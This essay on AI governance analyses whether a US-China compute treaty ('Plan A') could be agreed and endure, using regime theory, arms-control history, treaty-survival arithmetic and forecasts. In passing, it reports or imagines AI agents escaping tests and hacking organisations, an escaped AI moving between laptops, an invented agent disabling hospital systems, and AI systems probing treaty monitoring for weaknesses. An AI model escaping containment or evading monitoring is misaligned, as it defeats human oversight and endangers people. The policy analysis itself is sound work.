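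This separation helps the incident channel, which can survive a quarrel over tariffs that might close a linked channel. But it is a problem for a writer who wants to use this record to make a compute treaty plausible, because neither government has yet given up anything on AI in return for something else. Advanced chips, the good China most wants, became harder for it to get during the same weeks that the two sides were talking about safety.

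Both governments have something to bargain with. China has shown that it can withhold minerals and release them two months at a time, and the United States has shown that it can time its chip rules to suit a summit. A scenario branch could begin when one government first offers a concession on minerals or chips in exchange for something on AI, such as notice of large training runs. If Beijing instead closed the incident channel in response to a new chip rule, the issues would also be linked, but in a way that let the trade dispute hold up the safety talks.

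## Testing the premise that agreements last

China's latest suspension of its minerals ban lasts about two months. Plan A requires a bargain between the same two governments to hold for eleven years. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date because its halt could last decades. A scenario writer who uses either design has to explain why a government would keep an agreement after the leaders who signed it have left office and the balance of power has shifted.

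### Why an agreement might outlast the bargain behind it

Keohane expects governments to amend a regime they dislike, because creating a new one is difficult. This reasoning applies only to governments that still want some regime, since a government that wants no limits on AI would not need to create a replacement.

Stephen Krasner, who edited the 1982 journal issue that established the study of regimes, compared regimes and power to two tectonic plates. When states create a regime, its rules fit the distribution of power. Power then shifts while the rules stay the same, and strain builds until the regime suddenly gives way. On this view, a regime can survive for years after the conditions that produced it have gone, so several years of calm don't show that it is stable. The strain would build quickly under Plan A, which deliberately lets other countries catch up with the United States.

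Paul Pierson's *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) explains why institutions persist using an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level largely determined by the first few draws. Institutions develop like this when each step along a path makes the next step easier. Pierson, borrowing from the economist Brian Arthur, lists four conditions that favour this: high start-up costs, skills that improve with practice, benefits that grow as others join, and people who plan on the arrangement continuing.

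An AI agency could meet all of these. Its auditors would get better at auditing, other countries would write their laws to match its rules, and investors would plan around its limits. But Pierson wrote mainly about domestic politics, where a law binds everyone until a legislature repeals it. Treaties are usually easier to escape, because a state can leave by giving notice. The same process also entrenches whatever the treaty permits. If the deal allows ever larger data centres, their owners, workers and lenders will have a stake in keeping them, which will make it hard for later governments to reduce compute.

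### How often organisations and treaties end

In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray examined whether international economic organisations still did the work their members had founded them to do. About 52% were alive, about 10% were dead, and the other 38% were what she called zombies, which still existed but made little progress towards their goals. Organisations that could attract capable staff and act with some independence were more likely to stay alive.

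Scenario writers tend to overlook agreements that remain in force but stop working. A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement imagined how Plan A's limits on algorithms could decay this way without any country leaving the deal. In the commenter's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method, and its model seems smarter, though standard benchmarks don't show it. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom joined because an ocean data centre was harming fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody thinks the issue is worth a diplomatic fight. The commenter doubted that such a regime could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

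In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist. In related work she found that outside shocks were a leading cause, and that organisations were more likely to end if they were new, had few members or lacked a central structure. An executive council run by Washington and Beijing would be new and have few members.

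Treaties appear more durable. Laurence Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral agreements registered since 1945. That was more than most scholars had assumed, but only three or four withdrawals for every hundred ratifications. If two countries each had an independent 3.5% chance of withdrawing, the chance that at least one would withdraw would be about 7%.

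The 7% figure is unsuitable for AI scenarios. Most of the agreements Helfer studied have many parties, so the others can continue when one leaves, and many regulate matters that governments have little reason to fight over. A compute treaty would probably end if either leading power withdrew.

### What high compliance can hide

In the early 1990s, Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty commitments most of the time, and that violations usually come from unclear rules or a lack of capacity. If they were right, compliance would depend more on good administration than on threats.

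George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that compliance may be high because governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them. They define an agreement's *depth* as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Parties to a deeper agreement gain more from cooperating but also more from cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement.

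The compute-cap game shows the effect. The table gives illustrative payoffs for three caps and the lowest discount factor that sustains each of them.

| Cap | T | R | P | S | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below what both countries planned to train anyway | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.29 |
| The cap in the original example | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| A near-total halt | 9 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0.63 |

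A 1971 treaty bans nuclear weapons from the seabed and is still in force, but neither superpower had much wish to put them there. The first strategic arms agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but allowed each missile to carry several warheads, and both countries kept adding warheads. Neither case is much evidence of how governments would treat a ban on training frontier models, which American and Chinese companies are spending heavily to build.

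Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument means that a writer can't take survival rates from treaties in general and apply them to one that is deep for both leading parties. It doesn't prove that every well-kept treaty is shallow, because estimates of depth always depend on a guess about what states would have done without the agreement.

### How arms-control agreements ended

Arms-control agreements between rivals are a closer comparison. The dates below are for American participation.

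| Agreement | In force | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile |
| Open Skies Treaty, on observation flights | 2002–2020 | The United States withdrew, Russia followed in 2021, and the other parties carried on |
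| Iran nuclear deal | 2016–2018 | The United States withdrew, and Iran later exceeded the limits |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired without a successor |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1970 to the present | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the treaty continued |

In all four withdrawals, the American president who withdrew was not the one who had signed the agreement. Republican presidents signed the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, and later Republican presidents withdrew from them. All three had been ratified, although the Iran deal, which President Obama never submitted to the Senate as a treaty, was the easiest to leave. Even in a scenario where the vice president wins the next election, as in AI 2027, the treaty may therefore not last.

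The reasons arms control treaties ended also have counterparts in AI. The ABM Treaty restricted a technology that Washington had come to want. The INF Treaty did not bind China, which built up the kind of missiles the two parties had given up. A country outside a compute treaty could build up chips in the same way. According to the Quincy Institute, China and the other smaller nuclear powers usually stayed out of the Soviet-American agreements but kept forces too small to upset the limits. A treaty between Washington and Beijing would need every other country with advanced chips either to join or to have too few to upset its limits.

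#### New START

New START had most of the features that institutionalists recommend. According to the Quincy Institute, it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for data exchanges and 18 on-site inspections a year. Both countries met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, even though their relations were deteriorating. The treaty also had a standing body for complaints, the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* cites it as an example of the institutions that binding treaties create.

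New START had a ten-year term and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, could be extended by five years. The Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026) records that the first Trump administration held brief talks about a successor but did not act on the extension. Presidents Biden and Putin agreed to the extension in January 2021, days before the treaty would have lapsed. With three years of the extension left, the arms-control specialist Edward Ifft worried that the two sides would "fritter away" the time and face another crisis in late 2025 or early 2026.

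New START's inspections worked, but they could not protect the treaty between the United States and Russia from an unrelated war. Inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed, and in February 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries lost their last binding arrangement for checking each other's strategic forces, as Rakotoarimanga (2026) points out in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*.

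The treaty had few strong supporters in Washington, which made it easier to end. According to the Belfer Center's summary of complaints about arms control, hawks think it limits American freedom of action, breeds complacency and leaves China unconstrained. Doves object that governments use it to win votes for larger arms programmes and that it never produced deep, irreversible cuts. Plan A could also face opposition from two sides. Companies and defence officials would resent the slowdown, while people who want a complete halt would object that the plan allows compute to grow enormously.

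#### A rough rate, and where a compute treaty belongs

The five agreements that ended had been in force for a combined 97 years, so they ended at a rate of about 5% a year. At that rate, an agreement would have a 40% chance of ending within ten years. The sample is very small, and it overstates the danger because these agreements were chosen partly for having ended. Adding the NPT's 56 years lowers the rate to about 3.3% a year.

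The NPT has lasted for reasons that mostly would not apply to a treaty between the two AI leaders. It required little change from the many members that had no weapons programme, and one member's departure could not end it.

Under a compute treaty, countries without frontier AI would be in roughly the position of the NPT's non-nuclear members, and their part of the deal could last a long time. The United States and China would be restraining themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the ABM and INF treaties. The rest of the treaty depends on those two countries, so the arms-control record is a better guide than the NPT to how long it would last.

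### Why a pause might grow less stable

Tom Davidson argues that breaking Plan A would become more dangerous every year in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published in July 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The "dry tinder" is the computing power and unused techniques that would pile up while the deal held. By contrast, a limit of 1,550 warheads restrained its parties about as much in 2025 as in 2011.

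The calculation uses the scenario's own figures. Plan A restrains software from about 2030 but lets compute grow by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until 2033, or about a hundredfold in three years. Growth then slows, and compute increases by about another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion in 2033, after two tenfold increases, would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25 times faster than one in 2030. In 2040, after four, it would be 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600.

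A reader of the forum version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objected that compute isn't the only input. If an experiment takes a week to run, more chips won't make it finish sooner. The last column below shows how much this could matter, on the invented assumption that a tenth of the work takes a fixed time.

| Deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year | The same, if a tenth of the work cannot go faster |
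|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 365 days | 365 days |
| 2033 | About 100 times | 25 times | 15 days | 50 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | Under a day | 37 days |

The objection is strong against the single-day figure but weaker against the general worry. With the fixed tenth, the explosion still shrinks from a year to several weeks, but most of the harm happens by 2033 and later growth adds little. The factor of five per tenfold increase may already allow for some bottlenecks, though nobody has evidence that it would hold across four such increases. Kokotajlo's example of a country going from a year away to a month away by 2033 implies a factor of about 12, half of Forethought's.

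Under Plan A, the Consortium decides which published algorithms are too dangerous to use, so a government that broke the deal could immediately use all the forbidden ones. More countries and companies would also own enough compute to try. Davidson infers that each party would be tempted to break the deal first for fear that another was about to, and that any race after a breakdown would be more dangerous than one that had started without a deal.

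How bad this is depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an uncontrolled race in 2030 is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly be worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any intelligence explosion and the risk is 10%, Plan A creates the danger of an explosion.

#### Would either side destroy the compute?

To make an agreement last, Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, under which each country can disable or seize the other's new data centres. Forethought raises three challenges to this proposal.

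Detection might be too slow. Gan measures the response window in months, but here it would be days. If inspectors needed most of a week to confirm a violation, the explosion might be over, or the cheat might have copied its models and research to a safe place before losing its data centres. Davidson adds that a cheat could set millions of expert-level AI systems to finding weaknesses in the monitoring, and he proposes that all AI systems refuse to do this.

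Destruction might also be too slow, because a country that broke the agreement could secretly disable the shutdown switches in its chips and fly in troops to defend its sites abroad. A ban on military forces near the data centres would help, but it wouldn't solve the problem created by a third power. If Europe reached the AI frontier and put some data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States would have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's compute, and China might be working with Europe.

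Davidson worries most about whether a government would carry out the threat. In nuclear deterrence, retaliation answers an attack that has already happened. A government responding to cheating would have to attack first and would lose its own data centres in return, so the fear of retaliation protects the cheat. The government would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the cheat could quickly rebuild. By the late 2030s, these targets would make up most of the physical economy.

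China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario's 2040, it has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Each country also stores older chips where the other can't reach them, and China has 8% of this stored compute while the United States has 80%. If China carried out the threat, its compute would fall from a little more than half of America's to a tenth.

Suppose the destruction would wipe out 40% of everything a government values and leave a 10% risk of catastrophe in the slower race afterwards. The government would keep 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the value on average, so it should act only if it thinks the fast race has more than a 46% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the loss were only 15%, the threshold would be about 24%. Plan A relies on economic growth to make a breakdown too damaging to risk, but growth also makes the punishment more damaging to carry out.

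Davidson suggests programming reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without asking anyone. This would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could then wreck two economies, and governments would have to hand a momentous decision to the kind of system the treaty is meant to restrain. Friedman thinks the arrangement would be unstable even if people made the decision. Nuclear deterrence rests on submarines and other forces that can survive an attack, whereas data centres on foreign soil are valuable and exposed, which encourages seizure, sabotage or a strike before the other side moves.

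#### Limiting hardware instead

Forethought's alternative is to ban new compute and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Less potential for sudden AI progress would build up, so a breakdown of the agreement would do less harm and each side would have less reason to fear one.

Davidson gives two drawbacks of making progress through software instead of more compute. More compute lets developers run very large models that reason in readable language, while progress without it may push them towards smaller models that reason in internal codes nobody can read. Software also leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Better security would help, and so would favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale.

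He is unsure which approach is safer but would start with software because it is easier to reverse. Governments that later wanted more compute could build it, though this would take time. Governments that began with hardware and then found that they couldn't verify the deal would have to demolish extremely expensive data centres and factories.

A commenter on *AI 2040* proposed going further and destroying existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. The commenter estimated that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive it. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried about a secret project with perhaps 100,000 chips. Such a project could be decisive if there were no other compute, though it would gain little advantage in a world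 full of it. The commenter thought that spies would probably find the project and that most of its chips would fail after about five years.

Stockpiled compute protects against a secret project but makes an open breakdown of the treaty worse. Someone who expects the treaty to last but fears hidden cheating should therefore prefer Plan A's growth, while the hardware limit makes more sense if the treaty is expected to break in public.

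#### The authors' answer

Davidson raised this problem with the Plan A team before publication, and *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* points out that the scenario addresses it, largely through mutual destruction. That doesn't settle whether anyone would be willing to use the remedy. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, says the build-up is a good idea only if fast scaling has large benefits and both verification and the destruction of compute are reliable. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, which also defends the plan, accepts that a badly run pause can leave the world worse off, with more compute and no political will for a second attempt.

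The scenario also gives a reason to expect the deal to grow more stable. Once AI systems help to enforce the rules and lie detectors work on people, a government that refuses to prove its honesty reveals that it is cheating. *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the scenario's claim that international agreements are then "more stable than ever, because it's so hard to cheat." If the lie detectors work, they largely answer the challenge about detection, but they don't make a president willing to destroy an economy or help against a government that breaks the agreement openly.

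### Turning a survival estimate into a yearly rate

According to Friedman, Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A writer who needs the odds for a different period has to convert this figure into a yearly rate.

Dividing 48% by ten gives 4.8%, which is too low, because an agreement can fail in its sixth year only if it has survived the first five. The chance of surviving all ten years is 52%, so the yearly rate *r* satisfies

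(1 − *r*)¹⁰ = 0.52,

which gives *r* = 1 − 0.52^(1/10) = 0.063, or about 6.3% a year. Over five years the chance of failure is 1 − 0.937⁵, or 28%. Over the eleven years from 2029 to 2040 it is 51%. A halt that had to last thirty years would have a 14% chance of surviving, which is a serious problem for the draft by Scher and colleagues if their treaty is no sturdier than Plan A.

The estimate covers impairment as well as collapse, so it includes Gray's zombies. The figure for formal collapse alone would be lower. One of Plan A's authors, giving a personal view with wide error bars, put the risk to an international slowdown at 35–40% within five years, with about half from collapse and half from impairment.

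That estimate is higher than the 28% that a constant rate gives for five years. The five-year and ten-year estimates may come from different people and assumptions, but if both are right, most of the risk comes early. The table compares this pattern with a constant rate and a rate that rises steadily from zero. All three give a 48% chance of failure over ten years.

| How the yearly rate changes | Chance of failure in years 1–5 | Chance of failure in years 6–10, if the treaty lasts that long | Chance of surviving 15 years |
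|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (using 37.5% for the first five years) | 38% | 17% | 43% if the later rate continues |
| Stays constant | 28% | 28% | 37% |
| Rises in a straight line | 15% | 39% | 23% |

A falling failure rate is plausible for most institutions, since new ones fail more often, and it fits the authors' hopes for lie detection. For a treaty whose stakes rise, a constant rate overstates the chance of survival beyond the tenth year and understates how late failure is likely to come. On the rising path, a treaty that fails within ten years is more than twice as likely to fail in the second five years as in the first. If Forethought is right, there will be far more compute to race with by then.

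Early success is also poor evidence against a rising failure rate. On the rising path, 85% of treaties survive their first five years, and their diplomats could reasonably report that the agreement was working. A writer who accepts Forethought's argument should therefore let the treaty run smoothly at first and put the crisis late, when there is the least time to respond. A writer who trusts the lie detectors should put the crisis early, around the first change of president, and explain how the agreement survived that year.

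## Putting odds on a treaty branch and writing its premises down

A survival rate applies only to a treaty that already exists. To put odds on a whole branch, a writer also has to estimate how likely governments are to sign and how likely the agreement is to change what they do. Scenarios often treat these three questions as one, because the signing makes a natural climax and readers assume that the treaty will then last and work.

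Whether states join a treaty, whether they comply with it and whether it lasts are separate questions, and the answers can differ widely. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975, but the Soviet Union, one of its first parties, built up a huge secret weapons programme after joining. The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but did not ratify it, yet neither held another declared test in the following quarter-century. The United States and Russia kept within New START's limits for years before it expired.

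The three estimates also have to describe the same treaty. A shallow agreement is easier to sign and to keep, but it restrains less. A writer who takes the odds of signing from a modest deal on notifications and the benefits from a near-total halt will overstate the treaty's expected benefit.

### Premises that come true together

Signing a compute treaty depends on several premises at once. Suppose it requires political will in both capitals, verification that both governments consider adequate, and terms that both accept. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance of a shock, such as a serious accident that investigators trace to an AI system. The probabilities in this example are invented.

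| | Chance of this case | Political will | Adequate verification | Acceptable package | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.336 |
| No shock | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.024 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.49 | |

The chance of the branch is the chance of all three premises in each case, weighted by how likely the case is:

0.3 × 0.336 + 0.7 × 0.024 = 0.101 + 0.017 = 0.118, or 11.8%.

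Multiplying the averages in the bottom row gives 0.38 × 0.39 × 0.49 = 0.073, or 7.3%. That is too low because it treats the premises as independent, when they tend to be true or false together. A shock that alarms leaders would probably also release money for verification and make concessions easier to defend at home, so frightened governments would rarely fail to pay for inspection tools.

The error grows with the number of premises. If the branch also needs ratification, which has a 0.9 chance after a shock and 0.5 otherwise, the correct figure is 9.9% and the product of the averages is 4.5%. The correct figure is now 2.2 times the product, up from 1.6 times.

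Many forecasters distrust long chains of multiplied probabilities. In 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and estimated his chance at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* also multiplied a long series of probabilities, and it led to the same dispute. Critics of the method say that listing enough stages can push the odds of anything towards zero, partly because people forget that there may be more than one way to reach a stage. A defender replied that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had called the method a fallacy based on only two examples.

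The critics' point about other routes applies here, since a frightened enough leader might sign without an acceptable package. If that happened in a fifth of the shock cases where the package fell through, the package column would rise from 0.7 to 0.76 and the probability of the whole branch to 12.6%. The two governments could also restrain AI development without a treaty, if each regulated its own companies and matched what the other did. A writer who cares about restraint should estimate the probability of such routes separately and add it to the branch's.

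### What a warning shot has to do

In the example, about 86% of the treaty's probability comes from the case with a shock. The other 14% comes from the case without one, in which two governments sign because the arguments persuaded them. Scenario writers therefore have good reason to put a warning shot before the treaty.

Scenario writers have less reason to make a treaty follow from a shock, because the chance of a treaty is only 34% even after one. A shock with no treaty has a probability of about 20%, twice that of a shock with a treaty. A scenario set that includes a warning shot should therefore include a story in which the warning shot changes little.

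The shock also has to raise the odds of more than political will. If it raised political will to 0.8 but left the other two premises at 0.3 and 0.4, the branch would fall to 4.6%. This could easily happen. An accident that American officials blamed on a Chinese model would make a package harder to agree on. If the accident came two years before inspection tools were ready, governments would be willing to sign but would have little way to check compliance.

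Some shocks that make a treaty likely also make it less effective, because they come too late. In three or four of the war games that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, an escaped AI frightened governments into closing most data centres. When those games ended, the AI was still moving between laptops, and the United States, China or both were running a secret project on smuggled chips. If a quarter of shocks were like this and treaties signed after them were not counted, the example's 11.8% would drop to 9.2%.

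In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their tests and hacked other organisations, which was a real warning shot of moderate size. Within three months, the incidents had contributed to a dialogue between Washington and Beijing but not to any limit on either country. This is only weak evidence that such incidents don't produce treaties, because a treaty can take much longer than three months. The IAEA's statute came almost three years after Eisenhower's speech. But a writer should say whether the 0.3 refers to another incident like these or to something much worse. If it's the former, the figures in the shock row are probably too high.

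### From signing to restraint

The next step is to multiply by the chance that the treaty survives. Friedman gives Plan A a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. Applied to the treaty in the example, that leaves a 0.118 × 0.52 = 6.1% chance that it is signed and still working a decade later. If there is a 60% chance that governments would otherwise have exceeded its limits, the chance that it is signed, lasts and constrains them is 3.7%.

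The 60% should reflect only how demanding the treaty was when governments signed it. The survival estimate already accounts for treaties that weaken over time, so lowering the 60% for loopholes that open later would count the same failure twice.

A treaty's survival can also depend on how it came about. Governments that sign in a panic may lose interest once the panic fades. If so, a treaty signed after a shock should be given lower odds of lasting ten years than one that took years to negotiate.

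An agreement can also last without preventing the disaster it was meant to stop. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A is most likely to fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI early on, before they have gained experience, wrongly believing it is safe. In that case, nobody would have broken the deal. His second worry is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan unrelated to AI. He puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. If both that figure and the 48% are right, at least two-thirds of the deals that fail do so without a catastrophe, so a scenario can include a failed treaty without ending in extinction.

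Kokotajlo also says he might prefer a complete shutdown if he became convinced that stable deals can last for decades. His estimate of how long a deal would last helps determine which treaty he proposes, as well as how likely he thinks it is to work.

### Published odds

Estimates of the odds of an AI treaty often refer to different events. Friedman reports that the people behind Plan A individually gave it a 3–15% chance of occurring. The 80,000 Hours summary gives their range as 5–20%, for "Plan A (or something like it)". The second event is broader, which may explain the higher figures, but both ranges are secondhand. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the people behind the plan and the second most accurate of 413 AI forecasters in 2025, as saying that it "isn't likely to happen" but is worth pushing for.

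Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events, has two questions about an AI treaty. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* requires only that the two countries sign. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus collection of related questions, gives the figures for October 2025.

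| Question | Date of forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | October 2024 | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty | October 2025 | 16% | 25% | |
| Signed a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed a treaty | October 2025 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

In October 2025, forecasters put the chance of being party to a treaty at about five-eighths of the chance of signing one, for both 2030 and 2035. If the two groups of forecasters think alike, they expect many signed treaties to stall before ratification, as the test ban did. A scenario in which inspections start at signing leaves out that risk.

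The forecasts for signing fell by 9 to 21 points in nine months. Only 19 people answered that question in January and about 26 in October, so a few new respondents could have moved the median. All these forecasts predate the incidents and summits of 2026.

Even so, the figures are useful as a ceiling. A compute treaty between the United States and China would be one kind of treaty that controls or monitors AI, so it can't be more likely than the whole category. A writer who gives a halt signed by 2030 a 40% chance has to explain why the Metaculus forecasters were so far off in giving 26% to a much looser event. The ceiling for a demanding treaty is probably much lower. In October 2025, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), which runs to 2031, put the chance at 5%.

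The October 2025 forecast gives cumulative probabilities, so a branch in which the treaty is signed between 2035 and 2040 should start from the ten-percentage-point rise over those years, not from 50%.

Forecasts made for a particular set of scenarios are rarer. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran a workshop that built four scenarios set in 2030 and then had small teams forecast questions about them. Each team included technical experts, policy experts and at least one professional forecaster. About 20 people took part, and only five or six answered a typical question. The organisers warn that the results have "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily change them.

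The example's 11.8% is no more precise. Lowering every premise estimate in both rows of the table by 0.1 would give the branch a 6.7% chance, and raising them all by 0.1 would give it 19.3%. A writer who is that unsure of the inputs should say "somewhere between 5% and 20%", which is also the range 80,000 Hours reports for Plan A.

A plan can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn writes in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that he first thought "too many low probability things have to go right". He took this to mean that the plan was unrealistic, but then decided that it showed how hard the problem was. Greenblatt adds that a partial or badly executed version would still help. Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks that trying it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development.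 A treaty branch can therefore be worth writing at 5% odds, provided that its writer doesn't present it as the expected future.

### The starting point in late 2026

A treaty branch that begins in the present has to start from what governments have already accepted. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* at the United Nations in New York. Its first 22 signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the president of the European Commission.

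The signatories want companies to adopt mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

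The text doesn't name the IAEA, but standards and verification are two of the agency's main tasks. It also has the beginnings of the IAEA's bargain, because the signatories want countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. It has no equivalent of the NPT, because no signatory promises to give up a capability. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders don't explicitly call for a slowdown.

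A government could sign the Call while giving up almost nothing. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the Call isn't binding, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The first signatories did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. Of the five places where Belfield locates the key chip companies, only the Netherlands had signed. A branch could have these signatories found an agency without the United States and China, as Belfield expects American allies to do. But they could not withhold advanced chips from anyone without help from the United States, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

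The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence released its first thematic brief, on AI safety and the loss of human control, on the day of the launch. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. Such a panel can change what governments believe about the danger, and so change the payoffs in the prisoners' dilemma, but it can't tell one government whether another is complying.

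In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms (Stanciuc 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Company pledges don't oblige any government to admit inspectors, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked enforcement power.

The dialogue and incident channel between Washington and Beijing roughly match the second of the six stages that Scher and colleagues sketch, so a scenario that starts in 2027 still needs intermediate steps before a treaty.

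The package has the least support. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), an American think tank, writes that the first US–China dialogue on AI, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little because the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. Carnegie argues that Washington should again reject any deal that trades chips for safety commitments.

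On this evidence, 0.4 looks high for an acceptable package without a shock. But halving it only lowers the example's total from 11.8% to 10.9%, because that row contributes so little. A writer with limited time should focus on what a shock would change.

### A template for an honest branch

For each premise, the writer fills in five entries:

1. The premise as a claim about this story, with dates and names. "Compliance can be verified" is too vague to be wrong, whereas "inspectors notice a hidden site of 100,000 chips within six months" can be.
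2. Its grade of support, from stipulated to modelled.
3. The evidence, including the best evidence against it.
4. A sign that it is failing, which an outsider could observe before the treaty collapses.
5. An ending in which it fails while the other premises hold.

The fifth entry is the most useful check on the first. A writer who can't imagine how the story would change if a premise failed has probably stated the premise too vaguely or chosen one the branch doesn't need.

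The four premises from liberal institutionalism may not cover everything a scenario assumes. A reader who commented on the *AI 2040* announcement listed several unstated political assumptions in the scenario. One is that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as inseparable from rivalry with China, though many politicians treat them as separate subjects. Another is that AI companies will remain private, though the government has legal powers to take them over and angry voters might want it to. Writers tend to overlook assumptions that their friends share, so it helps to have someone who disagrees with the scenario read the list of premises.

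### The template applied to an IAEA-style branch

In this invented branch, an AI agent escapes from a test in May 2028 and disables hospital computers in six countries for four days. In September 2029, 45 states, including the United States and China, found an International AI Agency. Members declare every data centre above 50 megawatts, and inspectors count the chips there and re-run a sample of the recorded work. Members that comply may buy advanced chips and use the agency's testing laboratories. The agency doesn't cap training, but it makes a large secret training run much harder. In the main story, the agency still works this way in 2035.

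| Premise in this branch | Grade and evidence | Sign that it is failing | Ending if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political will.** The hospital failure persuades both presidents to accept inspectors. | Stipulated. The incidents of 2026 led to talks but not to inspections. | A year after the accident, neither government has proposed a text. | The other 43 states found the agency. It tests models well, but none of them is at the frontier. |
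| **Repeated interaction.** Neither power expects a decisive advantage before 2035. | Argued. With no cap to break, a cheat gains less than under a compute treaty. Against this, Trump said in 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence wins. | Officials in either country start to say publicly that a lead of a few months would settle the contest. | In 2031 the leading country stops declaring new sites. The other stops within weeks. |
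| **Verifiability.** Inspectors notice a large undeclared site within six months. | Argued for declared sites, where counting and sampling work. Supported only by analogy elsewhere, and the IAEA never inspected the nuclear powers' arsenals. | The gap between chip sales and declared chips grows for two quarters, or governments reclassify sites as military. | The agency certifies both powers in 2032. A defector then reveals a frontier model trained at a military site. |
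| **Issue linkage.** Members admit inspectors in return for chips and testing. | Supported by analogy with the NPT for most members. Stipulated for the United States and China. | Exporting countries delay licences for members that have passed inspection. | Members that never received their chips close their sites to inspectors and buy from a supplier that sets no conditions. |
| **Regime stickiness.** The agency keeps its powers after the American election of 2032. | Supported by analogy. The IAEA has worked since 1957, but it took well over a decade to gain full inspections. | Inspectors' posts stay vacant and the budget stops growing. | The agency still publishes an annual report in 2035. It has not visited an American or Chinese site for two years. |

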